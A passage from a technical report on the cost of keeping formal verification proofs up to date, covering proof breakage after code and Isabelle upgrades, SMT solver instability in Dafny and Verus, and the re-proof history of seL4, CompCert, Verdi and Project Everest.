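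By contrast, moving code into a helper function in `GCGraph.v` may break the proofs of a few lemmas. Once an engineer has fixed those proofs, the lemmas' statements are the same as before, so nothing that cites them is affected. When an invariant becomes false, the statements have to change, and every proof that uses a changed statement may fail in turn. The failures stop spreading only at a lemma whose statement the engineers manage to preserve.

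The graph can also hide a mistake. Rocq had already accepted Wang's main theorem when an audit found the old `no_backward_edge` condition still in the specifications of the C functions. If the condition had stayed, the proofs would still have passed, but the verified guarantee would have covered only memory without the pointers that the new version was built to handle.

*ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes by where the changed definition or lemma appears. Changing one that appears only in a theorem's proof can break the proof but can't alter what the theorem says. Changing a definition that the theorem's statement uses, directly or through other definitions, can alter the theorem's meaning, whether or not the proof breaks.

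Their example is a function `clamp` that forces a number into a range, and a function `score` that uses it with the range 0 to 100. Someone rewrites `clamp` from `max lo (min hi x)` to `min hi (max lo x)`. The two versions agree whenever the lower bound is no greater than the upper bound. With a lower bound of 5 and an upper bound of 0, the old version turns 7 into 5 and the new one turns it into 0. Every proof in the file still passes, but the change affects the definitions behind five theorems, including two about `score` that never mention `clamp`. In this case the theorems still express what people wanted, but a reviewer who looks only at what failed to compile would not know they needed checking.

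### New versions of the proof assistant

Even if a program doesn't change, its proof can break when it runs on a new version of its proof assistant. The most detailed evidence comes from Luan and colleagues, who studied the Archive of Formal Proofs, which has a version for each release of the proof assistant Isabelle. They checked the versions for Isabelle 2021, 2021-1 and 2022 with every later release up to 2023, which makes six combinations. In total they tested more than 21,000 files with over 10 million lines.

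Isabelle normally stops at the first error in a file. To find the rest, the researchers had it assume each goal that failed and carry on. They counted any command that ran for more than ten minutes as a failure, and if the same problem appeared in several upgrades, they kept only the first occurrence. They found 12,079 compatibility issues this way.

About 59% of the issues were syntactic proof errors, where Isabelle could not interpret a proof command. Most of these came from citing facts that no longer existed, which accounted for half of all issues. Another 26% were semantic proof errors, where the command was valid but no longer proved the goal. Errors in formulas made up 7%. The rest came from Isabelle's internal programming language, from imports and file structure, or from causes the researchers couldn't classify.

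The researchers then looked for the underlying causes, using a sample of 890 issues:

| Cause | Issues | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something has a new name or location | 341 | 38% | A proof option called `hide_lams` becomes `opaque_lifting` |
| The same concept has a new formal expression | 277 | 31% | A definition uses a conversion function instead of if-then-else |
| Isabelle's internal code has changed | 103 | 12% | An internal function takes an extra argument |
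| Automation has changed | 62 | 7% | The simplifier has new rules about `max` |
| Imports conflict or are missing | 50 | 6% | Two libraries both define the symbol ≈ |
| The module hierarchy has changed | 23 | 3% | The developers removed a class of bit operations |
| A concept has a new meaning | 23 | 3% | The degree of a graph node changes from an integer to a natural number |
| Unknown | 11 | 1% | – |

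So nearly 70% of the sample came from renaming and rephrasing, and only 3% from a change in what something means. Many of the repairs were correspondingly easy. Of the fixes the researchers examined for such problems, 36% were simple refactoring, such as substituting a new name, and another 22% only adjusted the last automatic step of an argument.

But 21% of the fixes involved defining or proving something again. This sample differs from the one in the table, so the percentages aren't exactly comparable, but re-proving was still far more common than changes of meaning. One reason is that a superficial change can affect something many proofs depend on. For example, rephrasing an induction rule doesn't change the mathematics, but every proof that follows the old rule now has the wrong structure.

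The automation failures are only 7% of the sample, but they are the hardest to diagnose. In Isabelle 2021-1, the developers added some true and useful facts about the maximum of two numbers to the rules that the simplifier applies automatically. A proof in the Archive that contained `max 0 ((X n - c)/2)` had relied on the command `auto` to finish. With the new rules, `auto` simplified that expression in an unhelpful direction, and since the simplifier doesn't backtrack, the proof failed. Replacing `auto` with `blast` fixed it. Finding which of several thousand rules caused the failure is much harder than making that edit.

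In the study, moving the Archive forward by a single release produced 3,007, 2,116 and 1,886 issues for the three versions, or about one per 1,100, 1,700 and 2,100 lines. At those rates, a proof of 200,000 lines, the size of seL4's in 2009, would have between 95 and 190 issues per upgrade. I wouldn't rely heavily on that range for any particular project, since the Archive contains a lot of pure mathematics and proof-writing habits vary. The range may also be too low, because an error in a definition ended the check of that file, so any later issues in it weren't counted.

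### A solver that changes its mind

Tools like Dafny and Verus avoid much of this because they don't use long scripts of names and tactics that can become outdated. But they have another problem, proof instability, in which a solver accepts a program and then fails on it after an edit that shouldn't matter, such as renaming a variable.

Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Sundance*, give an example that shows where this comes from. A function goes through a list and keeps track of an upper bound. Its loop invariant is that the bound is at least as large as every element so far. To check that one pass of the loop preserves the invariant, Verus writes a query with four parts:

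1. The current position `i` lies within the list.
2. The bound is at least as large as every element before position `i`.
3. The new bound is the larger of the old bound and element `i`.
4. Some element up to and including position `i` exceeds the new bound.

The last part is the opposite of what Verus has to prove, so if the solver shows that the four parts can't all be true, the invariant holds. To show this, the solver has to apply part 2 to the element that supposedly exceeds the bound. A person sees this at once, but part 2 stands for infinitely many individual facts, and the real query is about 6,000 lines long because Verus includes its general axioms about vectors and other standard constructs. The solver uses rules of thumb to choose which facts to try and in what order. Names and the order of the assertions can influence those choices, so a trivial edit can make the solver try unhelpful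 facts until time runs out.

For years the evidence for this was mostly complaints from developers. Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Mariposa*, using 17,043 queries from six verified systems, including a security hypervisor and a key-value store. For each query, they made 60 variants with the same meaning by shuffling the assertions, 60 by renaming symbols, and 60 by changing the solver's random seed. They gave the solver 60 seconds for each variant. They called a query unsolvable if statistical tests put its success rate below 5%, and stable if the tests put it at 95% or more. They called a query in between unstable, unless its successful runs were already close to the time limit.

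With the newest version of the Z3 solver at the time, 2.6% of the queries were unstable. In the worst project, the Dafny version of the hypervisor, 5.0% were unstable.

Even a small share of unstable queries matters, because a project needs all of its queries to pass. One of the key-value store's two versions had 5,325 queries, of which 155 were unstable. If an edit to a shared definition disturbs all 155, and each then has a one in ten chance of failing, the developer can expect around 15 failures unrelated to the edit. The one in ten is made up for illustration, and many edits disturb far fewer queries. But the study used finished projects, whose developers had presumably already fixed the most annoying cases.

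When the researchers raised the time limit to 150 seconds in two projects, the proportion of unstable queries stayed about the same. Some verifiers looked for instability by trying different random seeds, but this missed many cases that shuffling exposed.

Upgrading the solver made three of the six projects noticeably less stable. Between two versions of Z3 released in 2019 and 2020, 285 queries went from stable to unstable. The researchers searched the 1,453 code changes between those versions for the ones responsible. Two accounted for 192 of the 285 queries. Together they added 26 lines and deleted five, and they only altered the order in which Z3 arranges the parts of an "or" formula. Z3's developers had independently traced other failures to the same two changes and have since merged a fix.

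Changing to a different solver can be much worse than upgrading. The solver cvc5 could solve only about 14% of the Dafny hypervisor's queries, even after the researchers converted them to a format it could read. The projects' developers had used Z3 and kept adjusting their code until Z3 accepted it. Shah and colleagues note that their own benchmarks also favor Z3, because every query comes from a project already verified with it. In their newer test on Verus queries, though, cvc5 solved 95% within a minute, so dependence on one solver is not always this severe.

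### Where the instability comes from

Much of this instability seems to come from irrelevant assertions. In a follow-up, *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2024) found that solvers typically didn't need 96% to 99.9% of the assertions they were given for a proof. When the researchers deleted everything the solver hadn't used, 78% of the unstable queries became stable. This isn't a practical fix on its own, because you only learn which assertions matter after the solver has succeeded. A tool that guesses relevance in advance reduced instability by 29% for Z3 and 41% for cvc5.

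In *Cazamariposas*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues examined 615 unstable queries from 12 projects and traced the instability to a single formula in 61% of them. In one case, a Verus lemma was unstable because of an unrelated function in a different package. The file imported 27 packages, so the developer would have had little chance of guessing which function to hide. In a proof assistant, by contrast, an engineer can at least follow the chain of citations.

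People disagree about whether automation makes this instability unavoidable. No solver can settle every query of this type, so all solvers rely on rules of thumb that sometimes fail. But *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, by Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, argues that most of the instability developers meet in practice is ordinary engineering trouble. The researchers traced 11 unstable queries by hand. Six were caused by bugs in Z3, two by unsuitable settings, and three by users misunderstanding how the solver treats their hints. The Mariposa method had labelled three of the queries unsolvable because every variant timed out, but Z3 solved each in under a second once the bugs were fixed. I find this encouraging, but the researchers studied only 11 queries, which they picked because they were puzzling or fairly simple, and each took several days of work.

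*Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) reports that between 0% and 1.4% of queries were unstable in two Verus projects, which is better than most of the older Dafny projects. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, tested 60,000 shuffled queries from other uses of solvers. They found that harder queries tend to be more unstable, and that Z3 was unstable on 29% of the difficult queries from one bug-finding technique. They used a different definition of instability and selected queries on which a solver had timed out, so the 29% isn't comparable with Mariposa's 2.6%. The link between difficulty and instability is still a bad sign for large projects if their queries get harder as the code grows.

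The two styles of proof also differ in how a failure looks to the person fixing it. Ho and Pit-Claudel (2024) observe in *Incremental Proof Development in Dafny with Module-Based Induction* that a Coq proof tends to break early and display the goals it couldn't solve. A Dafny proof tends to get slower and less reliable over a series of small edits until it times out. The edit that triggers the timeout may have little to do with the cause, and there is no unfinished goal to start from.

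## What has it cost to keep the seL4 proofs in step with the kernel?

Re-proving a change to seL4 has taken between a couple of days and about two person-years, and the number of changed lines is a poor predictor of the effort. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) give the most detailed figures in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. Their largest examples date from the original project, when the team was still adding features to the kernel while proving it correct. For later work, the kernel's developers have published many completion dates and funders' names, but very few figures for effort.

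### Four kinds of change

| Kind of change | Example | Time to design and code | Share of the code | Re-proof effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local optimisation | Small speed-ups with no visible effect on behaviour | About 1 day | – | 2–3 days |
| Independent new feature | A system call that runs a short, fixed sequence of existing calls | 1 day | – | Under a week |
| Large cross-cutting addition | Interrupts, Arm page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 12% modified, another 37% added | 1.5–2 person-years, or 32% of the verification effort up to then |
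| Fundamental change to an existing feature | Reply capabilities | – | Under 5% | About 1 person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort |

A dash means Klein and colleagues give no figure. The 12% and 37% refer to the kernel's prototype, written in Haskell, which the team translated automatically into the detailed description between the C code and the abstract specification.

The team repeatedly made local optimisations and found that updating the proof always took little effort, roughly in proportion to the size of the change. In one case, the engineers cut a patch from about 20 lines to one because they already knew from the invariants that certain situations couldn't occur.

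Verifying one big optimisation, the kernel's fast path for messages, took about five person-months. One experienced engineer did it part-time over seven months and had to extend the verification framework. The work also revealed a few defects in rare cases, and fixing them made the fast path slightly slower.

There is only one example of each of the two large changes, so these figures are not averages. Interrupts and page tables touched or added code equal to 49% of the existing prototype and took 32% of the earlier effort. Reply capabilities touched less than 5% but took 17%, which is at least five times as much effort relative to the amount of code involved.

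If one person-year is 17% of the original effort, that effort was about six person-years, but the finished proof took 11 person-years of work specific to seL4. The 17% is probably a share of the work the team had done by the time of the change. One person-year is about 9% of the work on the finished proof.

### Why reply capabilities cost a year

A capability is an unforgeable token that lets a program use a particular kernel object, such as a piece of memory or a channel for messages. Programs on seL4 often send a request to another program and wait for the answer. To make this faster, the developers had the kernel create a *reply capability* in the receiving program whenever a request arrives. The kernel deletes it as soon as the receiver has used it to answer.

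This change was hard to verify because creating or deleting a capability is only safe if many conditions hold. Until then, the developers had carefully limited where the kernel could do either, but now it had to do both while passing a message. The engineers had to prove all the conditions for many new paths through the code, and on some of those paths the conditions turned out to be false. They then had to write a special-case proof or change an invariant, and each changed invariant needed a new proof across the whole kernel.

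As a made-up example, suppose that creating a capability safely requires 20 conditions to hold, and the kernel creates capabilities in three places. That makes 60 facts to prove. If message passing adds ten more places, that adds 200 facts to prove, even if each place is a single function call.

Establishing invariants also took 80% of the team's effort in the original refinement proof between the abstract specification and the detailed description. The other 20% went into showing that the two levels correspond. Interrupts and page tables needed many new invariants, which every existing operation had to preserve. They left the old invariants mostly intact, whereas reply capabilities broke old ones.

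### A year and a half of re-proof with almost no new code

The most lopsided case in the record falls outside Klein and colleagues' four classes. After 2009 the team wanted to prove confidentiality, meaning that a program can't learn information it has no right to. Such a property is much easier to prove for the abstract specification than for the C code, and refinement normally carries the result down to the code without extra proof work.

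This didn't work for confidentiality because the abstract specification left some choices open, such as which ready thread to run next. A kernel that picked the thread according to a secret bit in a program's memory could satisfy that specification and still leak the bit. So the team had to rewrite the specification to remove the choices that programs could observe, and update the functional correctness proofs to match.

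This took 18.5 person-months, nearly as much as the 20.4 spent on the confidentiality proofs. Changing the scheduler so that its decisions could not leak information took another 1.8. The work required only one other change to the C code, a minor one. These figures are among the more reliable ones available because the team counted every contributor's effort week by week, whereas many of the others are rough estimates.

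By contrast, the proof of integrity, which says that a program can't modify data without authorisation, took 7.4 person-months. Refinement does preserve integrity, so the engineers could prove it for the existing specification without changing the earlier proofs. Klein and colleagues estimate that proving it directly for the source code would have taken about ten times as long.

### From 200,000 lines to over a million

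The 200,000 lines of 2009 covered one version of the kernel on one processor architecture. By 2014, Klein and colleagues counted 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications. By 2019 the total was around a million, going by the title of Andronick's talk that year, *A Million Lines of Proof About a Moving Target*. *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) reports more than a million. The counts may treat specifications differently, so the growth rate is approximate.

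The kernel had only about 10,000 lines of C, so new code accounts for little of the growth. Most of it came from proving more properties of the kernel, and proving them again for other versions. Andronick rejects the phrase "the seL4 proof" because there are several proofs about several instances of the kernel.

In the first few years, adding the fast path, the security proofs, the proof about the compiled machine code, and a formal description of which program holds which capabilities took about 8.5 person-years in total. That's over three-quarters of the 11 person-years spent on the original seL4-specific proof. Most of the effort went into proving new theorems, so the total doesn't show how much work maintenance took. Nobody has published a separate figure for routine upkeep.

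### What a port reuses

When the team moves the kernel to a new processor architecture, it has to re-establish the proofs for that architecture, one after another. Kolanski, Andronick and Klein (2022), in *seL4 verification roadmap*, name the organisations that paid for each port. All three work at Proofcraft, a company that leaders of the seL4 verification founded in 2021 and that now does much of the proof work. The dates for the 64-bit RISC-V port come from microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* and Trustworthy Systems' *Proof that seL4 enforces confidentiality established for RISC-V* (2021). Those for the 64-bit Arm (AArch64) port come from Proofcraft (2026).

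| Architecture | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Funders include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 32-bit | July 2009 | 2011 | November 2012 | NICTA, DARPA, US Army |
| x86 64-bit | By 2021 | – | – | DARPA |
| RISC-V 64-bit | June 2020 | July 2021 | December 2021 | HENSOLDT Cyber, Trustworthy Systems |
| Arm 64-bit | April 2024 | April 2025 | August 2026 | UK National Cyber Security Centre |

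A dash means there is no such proof. NICTA was the Australian research centre where the project began, DARPA is the US military's research agency, and HENSOLDT Cyber is a security company.

The parts of the proof that don't mention the hardware carry over best to a new architecture. Klein and Kolanski describe splitting the proof into a generic part and an architecture-specific part, so that a port can reuse the generic part unchanged. The split worked well, but in 2021 it covered only some of the proof, and the team was still extending it in 2024. A port can also reuse the libraries for fixed-size machine words and the tools that translate C into Isabelle.

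Most of the proof work that engineers have to redo concerns memory. Each architecture has its own page tables, the structures that map a program's addresses to physical memory, and many of the kernel's invariants concern them. *Adapting to demand*, a 2020 talk at HCSS, a conference on high-confidence software, identifies virtual memory as the area most in need of better abstraction. Klein and Kolanski report that the work went much faster for RISC-V because its page tables have the same regular structure at every level, so the engineers could write one proof with the level as a parameter.

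A port has several separate parts. For the 64-bit Arm port in 2022, Kolanski and colleagues had funding for the invariants but still needed it for both refinement proofs and for porting the proofs about machine code, security and system start-up.

This makes it hard to infer effort from the dates. Trustworthy Systems (2022) dates the British funding, part of which went to Proofcraft for 64-bit Arm, to June 2022. The proofs reached functional correctness about 22 months later, integrity 12 months after that, and confidentiality after another 16, just over four years in total. Heiser (2026) had expected the last proof by the middle of 2026, so it was only slightly late. But nobody has said how many people worked on the proofs, or how much of the time they spent waiting for the next grant.

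RISC-V went from functional correctness to confidentiality in 18 months, and 64-bit Arm took 28. This doesn't show that ports are getting slower, because the Arm job was larger. Unlike the verified RISC-V version, the verified 64-bit Arm version supports floating-point arithmetic and runs the kernel in hypervisor mode, which allows it to host virtual machines, according to the seL4 Foundation.

Each finished port also adds work to later changes. Kolanski and colleagues note that any optimisation of the kernel requires updated proofs for every verified configuration it affects. The Foundation lists seven groups of configurations that are verified or in progress. If a repair took two days for one group and nothing carried over, it would take 14 working days for all seven. In practice a lot does carry over, because the generic part of the proofs is meant to be shared, but the worst case grows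 with every port.

### New boards at no proof cost

Porting seL4 to a new board with a processor it already supports is a much smaller job. The developers mostly have to specify which devices the board has and their memory addresses. Until recently, even this could break the proofs, because they depended on the constants for one board. Only a verification expert could then repair the proofs.

As a result, few boards had a verified kernel. When Proofcraft began work on the problem as part of DARPA's PROVERS programme, seL4 ran on 29 platforms and the proofs covered five of them, according to Klein's abstract in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025). The engineers then generalised the proofs to hold for a range of constants. Within a year the verified share of Arm platforms rose from 13% to 90%, and the kernel's developers added one new platform without involving proof engineers.

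That is the best result in the record, with no re-proof effort. It applies to changes where the code stays the same and only some numbers differ, and the team had to do the work of generalisation first. Still, it shows that some of the recurring work came from how the engineers had written the proof, not from the theorem.

### Mixed-criticality support

The mixed-criticality configuration, usually called MCS, is at the other end of the scale. It is for machines such as cars, where one processor may run both safety-critical software and software that can stop briefly without causing harm. The kernel has to stop the less important programs from using up the processor time that the critical ones need. MCS therefore treats time as a resource, like memory, and programs need a capability to use it.

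Proofcraft completed the functional correctness proof for MCS on RISC-V in June 2026. Work had begun by 2020, when HCSS's abstract listed the proof as in progress. Earlier additions to the kernel had been far easier to verify, and McInerney (2024) explains in *seL4 verification* why MCS was harder. MCS adds about 15% more code, including new kernel objects and system calls, and makes many existing functions much longer. It needs new invariants and disturbs existing ones. It also changes message passing and scheduling, the two main jobs of a microkernel, so it affects almost every part of the proof.

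One loop illustrates the problem. Under MCS, a thread can run only if it has a budget of processor time. The kernel stores the budget as a queue of refills, each of which becomes available at a set time. For the kernel to work properly, the refill at the front must be at least twice as long as the kernel's worst-case execution time. If it is too short, the loop merges it with the next refill until it is long enough.

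Suppose the worst-case time is 10 units, so the front refill needs at least 20. If the queue contains refills of 5, 8, 4 and 10, the kernel merges them in order, reaching 13, then 17, then 27, which is enough. Without the last refill, the kernel would reach only 17 before running out of refills to merge.

These few lines of code require several proofs. To prove that the loop always finishes properly, the engineers need to know that the total budget is never below 20. This must hold for every budget in the system at all times, so it has to be a new system-wide invariant, and every operation that could affect a budget has to preserve it. The engineers also have to rule out overflow when the kernel adds refills together. Finally, the C code stores the refills in a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory that wraps around at the end, while the specification describes a simple list, so they have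 to prove that the two match.

No figure for the total effort has been published, and Proofcraft's announcement describes it only as considerable. The six years or so of calendar time certainly overstate the effort, because the funding came in installments. Kolanski and colleagues list HENSOLDT Cyber, the US Department of Homeland Security and the seL4 Foundation as funders. In 2022 there was enough money to start the proof connecting the detailed description to the C code, but not to finish it. A donation from XCalibyte, a member of the Foundation, later paid for setting up the framework of theorems about the kernel's roughly 500 C functions. The seL4 Foundation's announcement of that step, *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation*, ends with a request for more money to complete the proof.

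The long delay created extra work because the team kept the MCS proofs on a separate branch while the main proofs continued to develop. Kolanski and colleagues complained that improvements to the main proof framework were hard to use on the MCS branch without duplicating work. The plan is to make MCS the default version of the kernel once it has all the existing proofs, but that is still some way off. Proofcraft is now porting the functional correctness proof to 64-bit Arm with DARPA's support.

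### A schedule that can change

Unlike most of the others, the 2026 change to the domain scheduler removed a restriction that the proofs had imposed. To stop programs from leaking information through timing, seL4 can divide them into domains and give each domain fixed slices of processor time. The confidentiality proof originally required developers to compile the schedule into the kernel, so a system had to use the same schedule for its entire lifetime.

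A single fixed schedule was awkward in practice because a virtual machine needs long time slices while it boots, or it may run out of time, and short ones later so that it can respond quickly. Proofcraft designed an interface that lets a system load several fixed schedules and switch between them in different phases. The confidentiality guarantee still applies, although the proof can no longer rely on the schedule staying constant.

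The change and its proof shipped in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 15.0.0 Release*, dated 31 March 2026. Proofcraft doesn't say how much effort the change took or who funded it. The change still shows that the team can loosen an assumption behind one of seL4's deepest security theorems without abandoning the theorem, more than 13 years after first proving it.

### How a change gets into the kernel

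According to the seL4 Foundation's *Pull Requests*, a change can be merged into the main version of the kernel only if it doesn't affect the proofs or comes with an updated proof. Anyone may propose a change without verifying it, but if it affects the proofs, it can't be merged until they are updated.

The quick check and the full proof run described earlier show whether a change affects the proofs. If the proofs fail, the contributor can fix them, ask the verification team for help or, for a bigger job, talk to the Foundation about finding funding or volunteers.

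The seL4 Foundation's *Contributing to kernel code* requires proof engineers to evaluate and approve any support for a new hardware feature that affects the proofs, ideally while it is still a design. This applies even if nobody plans to verify the feature, because verified and unverified configurations share most of their source code, and an unverified feature can easily require a change to a function that the proofs cover.

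During the first years of maintenance, the kernel team similarly tried out changes on an experimental branch and moved them to the main version only after discussing them with the verification team. Klein and colleagues note that the team did this because each move required re-proving.

### Verified and unverified kernels in one release

seL4 ships unverified configurations in the same release as verified ones, so new features don't have to wait for their proofs under these rules. MCS, for instance, has been a build option since version 11.0.0, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 releases*. People could therefore use it for years before its proof was complete.

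This keeps the kernel useful, but it makes the word "verified" easy to misapply. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warns users that downloading seL4 doesn't mean they have a verified kernel. One build option excludes features that would compromise verification, but the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Configurations* states that turning it on does not imply that the resulting kernel is verified.

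The difference is a practical one, as the security fixes in recent releases show:

- In 2024, the security fixes in version 13.0.0 all concerned configurations or parts of the kernel that the team had not formally verified, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024).
- The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* fixed a way to crash the kernel in unverified x86 configurations with hardware support for virtual machines. The defect had been there since version 4.0.0.
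- In July 2026, version 16.0.0 fixed a critical flaw in similar x86 configurations. A malicious virtual machine, working together with the program that manages it, could run its own code inside the kernel.

The release notes for that last version, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), also report a bug that affected every previous version, including verified configurations. On 32-bit Arm, a program with enough authority could crash the kernel by asking it to perform cache maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped. The proofs assume that cache maintenance works correctly, so the theorem still held, but it didn't rule out this crash.

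The MCS proofs exposed some of the other problems fixed in version 16.0.0. Finding problems this late is an expected drawback of putting code into use years before proving it. The next release, 17.0.0, focused on unverified configurations and on the parts of verified ones that the proofs don't cover. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting several of the issues.

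### "A bit of a black art"

Predicting how much work re-proof will take is "a bit of a black art", Gerwin Klein wrote on the project's mailing list (Gerwin, 2015). He was replying to someone who had asked in January 2015 how sustainable the proofs were and how much the code could change. Many cases are easy to predict, he wrote, but a change to something centrally important might invalidate a lot of the proof. The team had not seen this very often, though it was working on one such change at the time. In 2014, Klein and colleagues had also said that they couldn't quantify in general how much work a change would take and could only offer examples.

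Klein was still confident that the team could keep up, and described proof updates as significant but manageable work. Anyone who wanted a verified feature or port that the team hadn't planned would have to bring enough funding to make it worthwhile. In 2021, Klein and Kolanski told a conference audience that high assurance was commercially viable and that they were betting their company on it. The company has lasted for over five years, which is decent evidence that somebody is willing to pay for high assurance.

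Estimates based on this record may understate the effort needed elsewhere. Klein says the team tries to pick changes that are compatible with the way seL4 works. Features that would need a lot of rework stay on the experimental branch, sometimes for a long time. The published examples are therefore mostly changes that the team considered worth the trouble, and the most laborious ones may be missing from the figures.

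Support for several processor cores is probably the clearest example. Letting the cores execute the same kernel at the same time would change the execution model on which all the specifications and proofs are based. Proofcraft, with funding from Germany's Cyberagentur, is instead working on a version that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core. Applications can still use several cores, and much more of the existing proof should remain valid.

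The developers have passed up some improvements partly to avoid more proof work. In 2014, the verified fast path needed 227 processor cycles to deliver a message, while the team's best unverified version needed 188, about 17% fewer. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental reason why they couldn't verify the faster version, but the gains from each extra optimisation were shrinking and the code would still have to be re-proved. Even trivial clean-ups can be left undone for this reason. One constant in the kernel's programming interface, which marks the highest address available to programs, means different things on different platforms. In version 16.0.0 the developers kept it and added a second constant with a consistent meaning, because correcting the old one would have broken existing programs and required updates to the proofs.

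## What do CompCert and other long-lived projects add to the record?

CompCert's developers released 45 versions between March 2008 and February 2026, but their release history doesn't give the proof effort for any of them. The best figure comes from an outside team, which extended CompCert's main theorem in under two person-months. seL4's developers needed about a person-year for reply capabilities, and part of the difference comes from how the two proofs are structured.

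### CompCert's changes since 2008

These are some of the larger changes in CompCert's release history:

| Date | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| August 2009 | 1.5 | Full support for `goto` |
| March 2010 | 1.7 | Refined model of memory |
| September 2010 | 1.8 | 32-bit x86 processors; side effects inside expressions |
| July 2012 | 1.11 | Function inlining; formal treatment of floating-point arithmetic |
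| May 2014 | 2.3 | Verified parser |
| June 2016 | 2.7 | Formal account of separate compilation |
| February 2017 | 3.0 | 64-bit pointers and x86 processors |
| August 2017 | 3.1 | RISC-V processors |
| September 2019 | 3.6 | 64-bit Arm processors; a pass that removes some branches |
| November 2021 | 3.10 | Bit fields inside the verified part |

Adding a processor to CompCert requires a formal model of its instructions and new proofs for the last stages of the compiler. A new optimisation needs its own correctness proof. A new language feature can also change the compiler's correctness theorem. For example, CompCert emulated bit fields, the parts of a C data structure that take up only a few bits, before version 3.10. Since then, they have had a formal meaning that the verified part of the compiler has to preserve.

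CompCert's developers also have to keep up with the proof assistant. Of the 19 versions from 3.0 onwards, 14 added support for a newer Coq or Rocq. According to the release notes for version 3.13, the developers also adjusted some proof scripts for future Coq versions. These repairs are frequent, but the notes don't record how long each one took.

### Why one pass can change without the others

CompCert translates a program in a series of passes, each of which rewrites it or moves it closer to assembly language. For each pass, the developers prove that the output program can only behave in ways the input program could:

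`behaviours(output) ⊆ behaviours(input)`

This is a refinement proof, like seL4's, but each pass has its own invariant relating the states of the two programs. Because refinement is transitive, the theorems for the passes combine into one theorem for the whole compiler.

If somebody rewrites CompCert's constant propagation, the pass that works out values known at compile time, the new pass needs a new proof. The proofs of the neighbouring passes don't change, because they rely only on the rewritten pass's output behaving like its input. A kernel can't be divided up like this because its operations all work on the same data, which is why adding reply capabilities led to new proofs across the whole of seL4.

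All of CompCert's languages, from C to assembly, use one memory model, so changing that model could affect every pass. The developers refined it in version 1.7, and in version 3.0 they allowed pointers to be either 32 or 64 bits wide. CompCert most resembles a kernel in these two releases, so effort figures for them would be especially useful.

### Two attempts at separate compilation

The outside team's work is a good test of how well this design limits the effects of a change. CompCert's original theorem covered only programs in a single file, but programmers usually compile files separately and then link the results. *Lightweight Verification of Separate Compilation*, by Kang, Kim and colleagues, adapted the proofs of version 2.4 to cover separately compiled programs.

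For 13 of the 19 passes, compiling the files and then linking them gives the same program as linking them first and then compiling. The new theorem for those passes follows almost immediately from the old one. For the other six, the researchers mainly had to show that the compiler's analyses are still correct when they are applied to only part of a program.

They then proved a stronger version, in which each file can use different optimisations. This affected the six optimisation passes that work on one particular intermediate language. Those passes leave many instructions unchanged, so the old proofs already contained arguments for unchanged code, and the researchers could copy most of what they needed. The line counts for the stronger version show where the work went:

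| Part of CompCert | Lines before | Lines removed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six optimisation passes | 5,779 | 247 | 1,394 |
| Instruction selection | 2,686 | 86 | 320 |
| Register allocation | 2,219 | 0 | 14 |
| Stack layout | 2,894 | 0 | 10 |
| Proofs specific to Arm, x86 or PowerPC | 11,641 | 0 | 0 |
| Libraries and general theory | 118,251 | 0 | 3,119 |

The six passes grew by about a fifth, while the 11,641 lines of processor-specific proof didn't change. Across the whole development of 206,702 lines, the team removed 372 and added 6,284. It also spent much of its two person-months trying to understand the existing proof, work that CompCert's own developers wouldn't have had to do.

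The work uncovered two bugs. In one, an analysis made a wrong assumption about constants defined in another file, which caused a small test program to print 2 instead of 0. The old theorem didn't rule this out because the bug can only appear in programs with more than one file. The other bug was a false axiom about a piece of unverified code, which was assumed without proof.

Stewart and colleagues had already tackled separate compilation in *Compositional CompCert*, where they describe CompCert's original relations as too weak for this. According to Kang and colleagues, the Stewart version took about ten person-months and more than doubled the size of each pass. One likely reason is that all passes had to use a common invariant about memory.

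That is five times the effort, but the two teams proved different theorems. *Compositional CompCert* also allows programmers to link C code with handwritten assembly or the output of other compilers, but it left out the compiler's front end and three of the optimisations. Kang and colleagues chose a weaker theorem so that they could reuse the old proofs. The choice of theorem therefore probably mattered as much as the choice of invariant.

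Verdi, a Rocq framework for verifying distributed systems, is a case closer to seL4. Its developers used it to verify Raft, a protocol that lets a group of servers agree on the same sequence of commands even if some crash. *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol* (Woos, Wilcox and colleagues, 2016) reports that the proof needed 90 invariants and that maintaining it was the main difficulty even before it was finished, because proving one invariant often meant strengthening others.

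They responded by hiding definitions behind interfaces and writing tactics that find an assumption by its form instead of its automatically generated name. Kang and colleagues had the same problem with names, and some of their edits only changed `apply H1` to `apply H2`.

### Project Everest and the cost of standing still

Project Everest began at Microsoft Research in 2016, with the French institute INRIA and Carnegie Mellon University as partners. Its goal was to build verified replacements for the software behind secure web connections. Its cryptographic code now runs in Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel. *Project Everest* (Project Everest Team, 2025) gives an unusually frank account of what upkeep involved.

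The code is in F\*, a language that passes most proof obligations to the SMT solver Z3. A full build of about 1.3 million lines takes around two hours on a 24-thread server. The largest part that produces running code is the cryptographic library HACL\*, in which about 245,000 lines of source yield 135,000 lines of C and assembly. That is roughly two lines of source per line of output, compared with about 20 lines of proof per line of code for seL4. The two ratios measure different things because F\* users don't write out most proof steps.

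The team was developing F\* at the same time as the software written in it. In 2017 and 2018 the language was changing so fast that HACL\* stayed on an old version of F\*. Moving HACL\* to the current version and then keeping it up to date took nearly a year. The team also kept using a 2019 version of Z3 until 2024, largely because newer versions broke proofs.

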